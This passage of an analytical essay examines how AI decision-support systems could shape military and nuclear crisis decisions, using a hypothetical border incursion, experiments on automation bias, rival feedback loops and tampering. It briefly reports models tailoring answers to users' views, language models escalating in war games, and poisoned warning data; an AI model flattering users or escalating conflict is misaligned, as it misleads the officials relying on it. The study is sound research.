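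This is a good argument against demanding perfect transparency from machines, but a leader can do more with an analyst's answer than with a label. The leader can ask which reports suggest an offensive, who supplied them and what would change the analyst's mind. American intelligence agencies require their analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state their confidence and separate evidence from assumptions. Colleagues can then check the sources, even if the analyst is wrong about their own thinking. A superior willing to hear the answer could have asked the officers in the KGB's London station whether they believed an attack was coming, and learned that they did not.

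A language model can also cite documents and answer follow-up questions, but its answers are new text. Researchers disagree about whether a model has special access to the causes of its earlier output. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict the models' behavior better than other models' explanations did. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's output, and neither predicted its own output better than the other model did.

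Models can also misjudge sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that they trusted sources that used the language of careful methodology, whether or not the numbers made sense. Letting the models reason first did not correct this. Human readers can make the same mistake, and VRYAN's scientific appearance may have made the Politburo more willing to trust it. But an analyst who has dealt with a source for years may remember that its last three warnings were wrong.

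Analysts have track records too, but few include enough real offensives to measure their skill. Engineers can test a model on thousands of cases in a day, more than any analyst could work through.

The model has one clear advantage over a human analyst, who can't forget the trucks on request: A's staff can remove them from its input and run it again. An analyst who had run such tests during the quiet months could tell the leader, on the night of the incursion, that the system raises its estimate every September when B's brigades rotate.

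## How officials use advice they cannot check

An analyst who knows that State A's system raises its estimate every September may never speak to A's leader. The system's operator sends a message to a duty officer, the general staff turns it into a briefing, and an adviser presents it to the leader, with everyone along the way shortening what they received.

### How caveats disappear

On the night of the incursion, the operator writes that there is an 8.3 per cent chance of a planned offensive, that the system uses a low threshold for that label, and that trucks are common on this road in late September. The duty officer, who has six other messages to pass on, writes that the system "indicates a possible planned offensive". In the staff summary, which has room for one line per source, this becomes "system assesses planned offensive". The adviser tells the leader that, according to the system,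 B is invading. Each version is a passable summary of the one before, but the leader never hears about the probability, the low threshold or the usual September truck traffic.

In a similar case in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report falsely identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

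The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the report looked like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, discovered AI's role and halted the operation. An anonymous source told CNN that the episode almost started a war. That claim may be too strong, since a boarding is not an attack, but it would have been a dangerous way to begin a dispute between two nuclear powers.

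The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Anyone reading the answer in a chat window would have known it came from AI, but once it was in the standard format, commanders had no obvious reason to treat it differently from a report a person had written from checked sources.

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted a wrong answer from a machine, better than the commanders, who apparently did not know a machine had produced it and were simply trusting a colleague. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention how uncertain their sources are. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

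### A short list of choices

By the time a recommendation reaches the leader, someone has usually turned it into a list of options. Suppose A's staff offer three: do nothing, strike two of B's staging bases, or strike all five. The strike on two bases looks moderate because it is in the middle. If the options had instead been to send a drone, telephone B's government, move the soldiers into shelters or strike two bases, the same strike would have been the most extreme, even though nothing about B had changed.

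The first list of options also leaves out taking another look at the trucks. A leader can always ask for more options, but the staff have spent the past hour choosing targets and preparing missiles for those already listed, so preparation for a new one would begin an hour later.

### When saying no needs a defence

Suppose the adviser has read the operator's original message and doubts the label. If the adviser recommends waiting and B attacks, an inquiry will find that the adviser overruled a clear warning. If the adviser endorses the strikes and the alarm was false, the inquiry will find that the adviser followed the system, like everyone else in the room.

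The threshold formula also applies to an adviser's career. If wrongly dismissing the warning would hurt the adviser twenty times as much as wrongly endorsing it, the adviser's personal threshold is 4.8 per cent. The country's threshold was 52 per cent in the earlier example that counted the risk of nuclear war. At an estimate of 8.3 per cent, the adviser is therefore better off endorsing strikes that the country should not make. The adviser would also suffer in a nuclear war, but a 1 in 200 risk that everyone shares may worry an official less than being the only person named in an inquiry.

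*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. That gives some reason to expect officials to wait. But waiting feels like inaction only if nobody has recommended anything. Once the system has recommended strikes and crews are preparing the missiles, a human adviser has to act to stop them.

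In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Toni Erskine and Steven Miller focus on how AI could influence the decision to fight at all, while most of the debate about military AI is about how armed forces fight. They worry that AI could displace human judgement and lead to unintended escalation. Officials who routinely accept computer outputs may gradually lose their own expertise through disuse, and opaque advice could make it harder for a government to show that a war was legitimate. It would be hard to detect afterwards that AI had displaced human judgement, because the record would show a person approving every step.

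### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement, even when there is good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

Trusting automated systems too much and rejecting their correct output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system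 had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. They also randomized whether the advice was correct.

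The table shows the estimated chance that a participant changed their answer after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

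Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI deferred to it more than people with none or a lot. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Deference peaked near the average score for AI background, so national leaders may be especially prone to defer if they know about as much about AI as everyone else.

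Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer could improve it. The people with the most background in AI changed their answers even less often than those with the least, which by itself could be a sign of aversion. Participants who had done badly in the practice rounds provide better evidence. The share of their changes that were improvements rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

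In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of the advice they received, compared with 23 per cent for 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

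However, the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft. The public identified 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice on it, whatever they know about AI. Kahn and colleagues adjust their statistical tests for individual differences, but the raw rates at which people changed their answers still reflect both skill and attitude.

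The description of the testing was also unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets could not have known that, and outside an experiment, testing should matter. But A's officials may hear the same reassurance from a contractor that has never been able to test its model on a nuclear crisis.

*Black Box Warfare*, the largest of these experiments with military personnel, tested a close replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli personnel. Participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could do heavy collateral damage, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

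The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, cited by Keating, reported, however, that personnel in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds for each decision were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the most important judgement before any operator looked at a name, as an engineer might by building a twenty-to-one ratio into A's system.

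Aversion is a poor safeguard against false alarms when it amounts to general suspicion. Of A's 108 flagged incursions, 9 were real offensives. An official who rejected half the flags at random would keep 54, of which four or five would be real. The remaining flags would be no more reliable than before, and A would have lost about half its correct warnings. An official who used knowledge of B's army to reject the 54 flags that came during troop rotations would overrule the machine just as often but lose only one correct warning, so eight of the remaining 54 flags would be real.

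### Advisers in simulated crises

Identifying an aircraft is a puzzle, whereas A's leader has to judge what B intends. Crisis exercises come closer to that problem. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran one in which players advised a national leader during a crisis among four invented countries. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report that AI's role grew as the exercise went on, from combining data to supporting decisions and then to helping choose targets.

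The players trusted human sources more than machines and discounted the output of the decision-support tools. They mostly accepted a program for limiting casualties but were much more wary of one that analysed the risk of escalation, which was the closest to A's system. Even so, they were willing to leave the systems on during the crisis to see how well the tools performed.

The exercise is good evidence that officials do not always defer to machines, but Wehsener and colleagues did not measure how large the gap in confidence was. The players included AI researchers who knew what to ask, and the results would probably have been very different among decision-makers without that knowledge. Some players suspected that people overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. The exercise is also several years old, and Wehsener and colleagues expected that distrust might fade as AI became more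 familiar.

Distrust of machines can protect people only if they know a machine is involved. Unlike the players, the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know.

People may also be less cautious when AI has a modest role. According to Virginia Commonwealth University, the researcher Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had it as a decision-support tool, and some faced AI with the authority to make decisions. When AI was in charge of several parts of the response, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much more as people do in a traditional crisis. A system that only gives advice may therefore not make officials as cautious as a more powerful one would.

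In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) examined whether AI affects military decisions in a crisis. According to Lin-Greenberg's summary for the Cato Institute, the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected the decisions of American national security practitioners in survey experiments. Practitioners evidently do not regard AI and people as interchangeable, but the effect could reflect too much trust in AI, too little, or a sensible adjustment.

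### Difficulty, stakes and recent mistakes

People are more willing to take advice when a question is hard. In the harder rounds of their aircraft test, Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after advice from an AI and about 4 points more often after advice from a human. In three online experiments, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*) found that participants relied more on advice from algorithms, relative to the influence of other people, as the task became more difficult.

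A's officials have little time to judge what B's leaders intend, and few questions they face are harder. This should make them rely more on the algorithm, but the stakes may make them rely on it less if they react to a possible war as the Israeli personnel reacted to collateral damage. None of these experiments shows which effect would be stronger when a decision is both extremely hard and extremely dangerous.

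Officials will also remember how the system has performed lately. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after it failed. A's model produces 11 false alarms for every correct warning, so there is a 65 per cent chance that its first five flags will all be false, even if it is working as designed. Officers who have responded to five false alarms may ignore the sixth flag.

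A model's good record can lead officials to rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A's model raises no alarm in 892 of the 1,000 recorded incursions, and only one of those 892 was an offensive. Officers who get used to the model being right when it raises no alarm may stop watching the border carefully, and the one offensive it misses would then come as a surprise.

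### Whether explanations help

In the Israeli experiments, adding explanations to the screen reduced aversion and led participants to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. The second result is more encouraging, because lower aversion helps only when the recommendations are good. An explanation that makes people accept every recommendation more readily will also make them accept more mistakes.

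Kahn and colleagues cite findings that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Automation bias fell most with designs that made people question the output and verify it independently.

This difference would matter on A's screen, where the same model could display either "Trucks: 5 points, radio traffic: 2 points" or "Are B's brigades rotating this week?" The scores look more scientific and give the adviser something to repeat to the leader, but the question gives the adviser something to find out.

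Officials and engineers may mean different things by an explanation. Wehsener and colleagues noticed that AI researchers used "explainability" for technical methods built into a model, whereas policymakers often meant an expert's ability to tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. A leader who is told that a system is explainable may therefore expect to hear the reason for its conclusion but receive a technical output, such as a bar chart.

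### Too much information and too good a story

Slovic and Lin fear that current AI could amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots as well as flood them with information. Slovic, a psychologist, has studied one such blind spot, psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk. A's leader may feel the loss of 20 soldiers at the outpost deeply, yet feel little more about two million deaths than about two hundred thousand. Putting all three figures in a table will not correct the numbing, and adding 30 more rows will make it harder to notice.

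Officials can also mistake a long text for a large amount of evidence. A tired adviser may feel more certain after reading ten pages about the incursion, even if a language model wrote them all from one set of truck photographs.

The model can also turn its estimate into a story, in which B's tanks cross at dawn, capture a bridge and take the nearest town, then B's president gives a speech and demands A's surrender. Each new detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true in full. If each of these five events has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has about a 17 per cent chance.

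People often judge a detailed forecast to be more likely than one part of it. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story more believable.

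Repetition might strengthen the effect. Staff who have watched a simulated B invade 200 times may start to think of invasion as the normal outcome, although the simulations are evidence about the model, not about B. If they then write plans for an invasion, later officials may treat those plans as a sign that the danger is real. Planners have used invented scenarios for decades, and a good exercise teaches them to expect surprises. But traditional exercises take weeks to prepare, whereas a language model can produce a new and convincing invasion scenario every minute during a crisis.

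### When a machine widens the choice

The same ability to produce scenarios could help leaders who have settled on one interpretation too early. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that an AI assistant could challenge leaders' assumptions and suggest unconventional ideas while leaving the final decision to them. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler also think a machine's detached analysis could help leaders see a crisis from the rival's point of view and find more opportunities for restraint.

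There is a little evidence that AI can widen the range of options. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares a human council of advisers with an AI one in a war game about the Taiwan Strait. On every turn, the AI council offered a long list of recommendations covering nearly every angle, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and public communications. The human council concentrated on the few issues it considered most pressing.

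The longer list shows that AI can supply options people leave out, but not that those options were better. A leader with ten minutes may need the human council's sense of priorities more than extra options. A model could write the long list and people could shorten it, but those people would then have the same power to frame the choice that A's staff had with their three options.

A program can also challenge a group without the career risk that a junior officer might take by saying that the trucks are harmless. But the group risks just as little by dismissing the program's answer. Gema and colleagues found that models sometimes fit their answers to a user's views, so the program may not disagree at all. The Carnegie Endowment therefore warns that AI could make groupthink worse.

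Examining unfamiliar advice from a machine takes time. The Carnegie Endowment points out that slower decisions could make a country lose the initiative but could also have benefits. If A's leader spends half an hour on the question and a drone reaches the trucks in that time, the delay will probably have been more useful than the advice.

Technical experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise were more comfortable with algorithms that suggest ideas for people to check than with algorithms whose output is treated as verification. By that standard, A could safely use even an opaque algorithm to suggest that B's brigades may be rotating, but not to determine whether B is planning an offensive.

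## How a rival responds to algorithmic advice

Suppose that on the night of the incursion, A's leader orders precautions instead of the strikes. State B observes those precautions through its own decision-support system, which estimates the probability that A is about to attack. A local commander launched the incursion without orders from B's government, and B's leaders are now trying to work out how A will retaliate.

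### Precautions that look like preparations

At the start, A puts the chance that B is planning an offensive at 8.3 per cent, and B puts the chance of an attack by A at 5 per cent. A spreads its aircraft among several airfields, some near the border, so that B cannot destroy them all at once. According to B's records, this move is six times as likely when A is planning an attack as when it is not. B's system therefore raises the odds of an attack from 1:19 to 6:19, or 24 per cent. B scatters its mobile launchers to protect them, and A's system makes the same kind of calculation about B.

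| Move | A's estimate that B plans an offensive | B's estimate that A plans an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before any precautions | 8.3% | 5% |
| A spreads out its aircraft | 8.3% | 24% |
| B scatters its launchers | 35% | 24% |
| A calls up reserves | 35% | 65% |
| B calls up reserves | 77% | 65% |

Neither government has decided to attack, but A's estimate is now well above 52 per cent, the threshold for action in the earlier example that included the risk of nuclear war. Ashley Deeks, in a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), lists unintended interactions between two AI systems as a possible source of error in decisions to use force.

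Each system wrongly treats the rival's moves as if its own side had done nothing. In A's records, B scattered its launchers in 90 per cent of planned offensives and 15 per cent of harmless incursions, which gives the factor of six. But in those harmless cases, A had not moved its aircraft shortly beforehand. If B would scatter its launchers 80 per cent of the time after such a move, even with no plan to attack, the correct factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. A's estimate should then rise only to 9.3 per cent. If the same is true of the reserves, the final estimate should be 10.3 per cent.

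To get this right, A's system needs data on A's own moves and on past cases that show how B reacts to them. A's staff can check for part of the problem by removing A's moves from the input and running the system again. If the estimate stays at 77 per cent, the system is not accounting for B's fear.

The KGB's headquarters and its London station created a similar loop inside one organisation. In the border crisis, the loop runs between two rival governments, and neither can inspect the other's part of it.

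### When the loop settles

Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described arms races with a pair of equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give them in this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In Richardson's model, x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, but they can also stand for how far A and B have raised their military alert. The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's alert changes. A raises its alert in response to B's with strength k, while the burden of staying on alert lowers it with strength a. The constant g is A's hostility that does not depend on B's alert, such as anger over the incursion. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for B.

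In Faria and Martynyuk's interpretation, a and b represent the two countries' self-restraint, and k and l represent their fear of each other. The loop settles if ab is greater than kl and runs away if ab is smaller.

In a numerical example, the two sides respond in rounds, their reaction strengths a and b both equal 1, and the incursion adds 10 points of alert on each side. In each round, a country's alert is 10 plus its reaction strength times the rival's alert in the previous round.

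| Reaction strength of both sides | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 34 | 47 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 54 | 99 | No limit |

A loop that settles can still be dangerous. At a strength of 0.9, both alerts level off at 100 points, ten times the original 10. If A's plans call for strikes at an alert of 40, A will strike in the fifth round, long before the loop settles.

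One government can sometimes prevent a runaway by itself, because the outcome depends on the product of the two strengths. If B's strength is 1.5, A can do this by keeping its own below two-thirds. With A's strength at 0.5, alert levels settle at 60 for A and 100 for B. A's generals would have to accept being less ready than their rival, which may be hard to defend during a crisis.

In 2011, two simple computer programs drove up each other's prices in a runaway loop. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for an out-of-print book about flies. Eisen (2011) explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the seller profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. They peaked at the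 figure in Eisen's title before somebody apparently noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23.

Each rule probably made sense to the seller using it. Eisen guesses that profnath wanted to slightly undercut its competitor, and that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy if anyone ordered one. Eisen could work out both rules because the prices were public, but B cannot see A's estimates, and A's own staff may not know the rule that produces them.

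Faria and Martynyuk also prove that when both sides respond to old information, a long enough delay makes the alerts swing up and down instead of settling, even when ab is greater than kl. With reaction strengths of 0.5 and time measured in hours, this happens when the delay exceeds about 63 minutes.

This is a weaker argument for faster software than it appears, because the equations delay each country's response to its own alert as well as to its rival's. If each country corrects for its own alert immediately and only its response to the rival is delayed, the loop is stable for any delay, provided that ab is greater than kl. Under those conditions, a half-hour pause to send a drone would not make the loop unstable.

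Richardson assumed in his arms-race equations that people follow fixed traditions and mechanical instincts. This is a harsh view of leaders, who can decide to stop, but it better describes a trained model, whose weights normally stay the same throughout a crisis. The equations are therefore most useful as a warning about what happens if both governments do what their systems recommend.

### Signals the model has not seen before

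To stop the loop, a government has to convince its rival that it is not about to attack. Saying so is weak evidence, because a government planning a surprise attack would say the same. Leaders therefore use costly signals, actions they would be unwilling to take if the message were false. If B sends its fuel trucks 100 kilometres back from the border in daylight, it gives up the chance to attack for several days, which a government planning an offensive would be reluctant to do. Costly signals can also show resolve, as when a country stations its troops in an ally's territory, where an attacker would have to fight them.

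An experienced analyst who had never seen B withdraw its fuel could still ask why B would do it. But if no crisis in the model's training data included such a withdrawal, A's threat estimate may hardly change. It could even rise if long columns of trucks often preceded attacks and the model doesn't account for their direction. A language model might do better, since its training text includes much about deterrence and signalling, but its interpretation of a new signal could be plausible and still wrong.

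RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study of conventional conflicts, concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In its war game, players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Those systems could act by themselves, so the result applies less directly to software that advises a leader, although the problem of interpreting signals applies to both.

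Suppose the two leaders speak by telephone, and B's leader asks how B could lower A's estimate. A's leader does not know. A's engineers might know that 27 trucks instead of 60 would reverse the recommendation, but telling B this would also tell B how to hide a real offensive. A therefore has a reason to keep quiet about its system even when its engineers understand it, and B has to guess which gestures will lower the estimate.

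### Tampering and the suspicion of tampering

A government planning a surprise attack would benefit if its rival's system gave a low estimate of the risk of attack. A third country that wanted the two to fight might try to raise that estimate. Either could try to influence the data the system receives or the examples engineers use to train it. Experts convened by RAND worried that commanders might launch strikes on advice from AI assistants that someone had fed wrong information, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

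Militaries have long tried to deceive each other's analysts with decoys such as dummy tanks. Deception is harder to guard against when the system is opaque, because its users may not know which details affect the output and therefore which ones to protect. An attacker who has studied a similar model might know more about the system's weak points than the officials who rely on it.

Suspicion of deception can do harm even if nobody attempts any. Suppose A's officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has tampered with the data so that the system will raise an alarm whatever B does. They would then expect an alarm in 92 per cent of planned offensives and 28 per cent of harmless incursions, instead of 90 and 10 per cent. Their estimate of the chance that a flagged incursion is part of a planned offensive would fall from 8.3 to 3.2 per cent. For a leader whose threshold for striking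 is 4.8 per cent, that suspicion alone changes the advice from striking to waiting, even during a real offensive.

Officials who suspect instead that tampering has silenced the system are less reassured when it raises no alarm. If they put the chance of such tampering at 20 per cent, the probability of an offensive when there is no alarm nearly triples, from 0.11 to 0.31 per cent. That is still small, but it may be enough to keep forces on alert that would otherwise have stood down.

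A rival could spread a rumour of tampering without touching the algorithm. The rumour could backfire. If the government using the algorithm concludes that the rival has interfered with its warning data, it may see the interference as preparation for an attack, much as a state might misread an attack on its radars.

In Erskine's collection, Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, and advises states to hesitate before replacing people with machines that are no more accurate. If one state struck its rival because of corrupted data, the rival's leaders would have no way to check the explanation that software was to blame.

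### Facing a rival with unknown software

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested how people respond when they do not know how far a nuclear-armed rival relies on AI. According to its paper *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, took part in two exercises. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that they told only one group what Purple's AI could do.

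Purple's moves followed a script that escalated the crisis regardless of what the players did. In the first round, each player picked three responses to a crisis from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, they responded to limited strikes on Orange. In the third, Purple hit Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons.

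On most measures, the groups did not differ significantly. Both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and both gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. In the first round, the group that did not know Purple's capabilities made 60 per cent of its choices at the third of six levels of pressure, compared with 36 per cent for the other group, though the average level of pressure was about the same. CSIS interprets the choices at that level as probes of Purple's abilities and resolve.

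The only significant difference came in the third round. Players who knew Purple's capabilities chose limited strikes and talked about signalling to both its leaders and its algorithms. Those who did not know chose a more aggressive conventional response, which they described as escalating to de-escalate. If B reasons the same way, A's secrecy about its system could lead B to strike harder once fighting has started.

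This is suggestive evidence from a small experiment. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If they were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 26 per cent. The many results without a significant difference are equally uncertain, since a test with 29 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so they do not justify the report's statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The script also prevented Purple from rewarding restraint, so the games could not show whether a loop would settle.

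In their discussions, players worried that Purple's warning systems might misclassify extra reconnaissance flights as preparations to attack, but they thought the flights were worth the risk. Some expected the algorithms not to raise an alarm, because training data contains far more reconnaissance than war. But a system with a low action threshold could still recommend a response.

Players who knew about Purple's AI also considered slowing the crisis by confusing the software that advised its leaders. Others feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave bad algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse. B's leaders would face the same choice about A's system. Attacking it might delay A's strikes or freeze the estimate at 77 per cent just as B began to withdraw.

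### Threats that a computer would carry out

Some governments might want a rival to know about their software because the rival would fear it. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) studied threats in which a computer, once switched on, could launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Handing the decision to a machine could make the threat more believable, because the leader gives up some of the ability to back down.

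In a scenario set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version, humans keep control of the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

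| | UK public, September 2023 | UK public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
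| Did it make an accident seem more likely? | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant effect |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin in each version. The second study removed sentences that stressed whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which weakened the contrast between the versions.

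The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling. Automation made them more willing to back down, but it did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought that an automated threat gave them a better excuse to retreat. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), calls the automated threats "more credible", which is true of the public samples but not of the politicians.

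A's system only gives advice, so if A's leader told B that it had recommended strikes, B could reply that the leader was free to ignore it. The recommendation might make a threat to strike somewhat more credible if B believed that A's officials always followed their system, but these experiments did not test that.

They also measured opinions about a single threat, with no moves after it. In Payne's games, language models usually responded to nuclear escalation by escalating further. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, and warn that the apparent bargaining advantage might tempt a government to build one despite the higher risk of nuclear war.

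### The fear of losing the deterrent

B's reaction to A's system also depends on whether B's nuclear forces could survive an attack. Benjamin Zala, a scholar of international relations at Monash University, argues that judging the risks of AI in nuclear command requires considering strategic non-nuclear weapons, such as accurate conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. In a policy brief in Erskine's collection, he writes that these weapons make nuclear deterrence more fragile and crisis signalling more complicated.

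Zala wants to separate two dangers that people often discuss together. One is automation that removes humans from the decision to use nuclear or strategic non-nuclear weapons. The other is AI that informs human decisions, particularly by assessing early warnings. A's system is the second kind, and it threatens B more because A also has non-nuclear missiles that could destroy B's launchers.

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. The usual protection is a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons would survive to retaliate. Suppose state B has 20 mobile launchers, and its rival, state A, can destroy any launcher that its software finds. If the software has an 80 per cent chance of finding each launcher, B can expect four to survive. At 95 per cent, B can expect only one to survive, and there is a 36 per cent chance that none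 will, assuming that the chance of finding each launcher is independent of the others. B may then feel pressure to launch on warning or to strike first, even though A's improved software has made no mistake.

B's fear depends on what B believes about the software, and B may be badly wrong. The experts in Defense One's 2018 report warned that faster analysis and more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable and push them into drastic steps. Conversely, *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the less reason they have to take dangerous risks with AI.

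Zala also sees ways for AI to make deterrence more stable. Pattern recognition could help a state detect unusual activity around its forces and become more confident that they would survive. Zala would limit AI-assisted warnings to tasks such as calculating how to move forces out of danger, which is much safer than using them to decide on a launch. But B moving its launchers out of danger also raised A's estimate from 8.3 to 35 per cent, so even the safer use depends on the rival being able to recognise it.

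### When better information calms a crisis

CSIS argues that writers who fear AI often overlook how more information can reduce tension. Rivals fight partly because they misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and algorithms that reduce this uncertainty could support deterrence. In the border crisis, a system could prevent a war by showing A's leader that the trucks carried food and bedding.

In Erskine's collection, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes hope that AI can help leaders see a crisis from a rival's point of view, a skill they call "security dilemma sensibility". It includes accepting that the rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have contributed to that fear. They support their case with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, but warn that AI cannot replace trust built through direct contact between leaders.

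In the calculation about B's launchers, this would require A's system to treat "B is frightened" as a serious explanation and to include A's own moves in the evidence for it. The system would then report 9.3 per cent instead of the cruder system's 35, and A would have less reason to call up its reserves. In Richardson's terms, better information would lower A's reaction strength. That could steady the loop even if B's system stayed as crude as before, provided B noticed that A had held back.

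More accurate information about a rival's intentions, including how afraid it is, can calm a government, but more accurate information about where the rival's launchers are can make the rival more afraid. The calming effect is strongest when both sides have forces that would survive even if the other side knew a great deal about them.

B may also have to reveal military information to be believed. If it is moving launchers away from the border, letting A's satellites photograph them would help reassure A, but the photographs would also show A where to target them.

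## Rules and safeguards

Governments can also try to reassure one another before a crisis by promising to limit what they let software do. Some promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information used to make that decision.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

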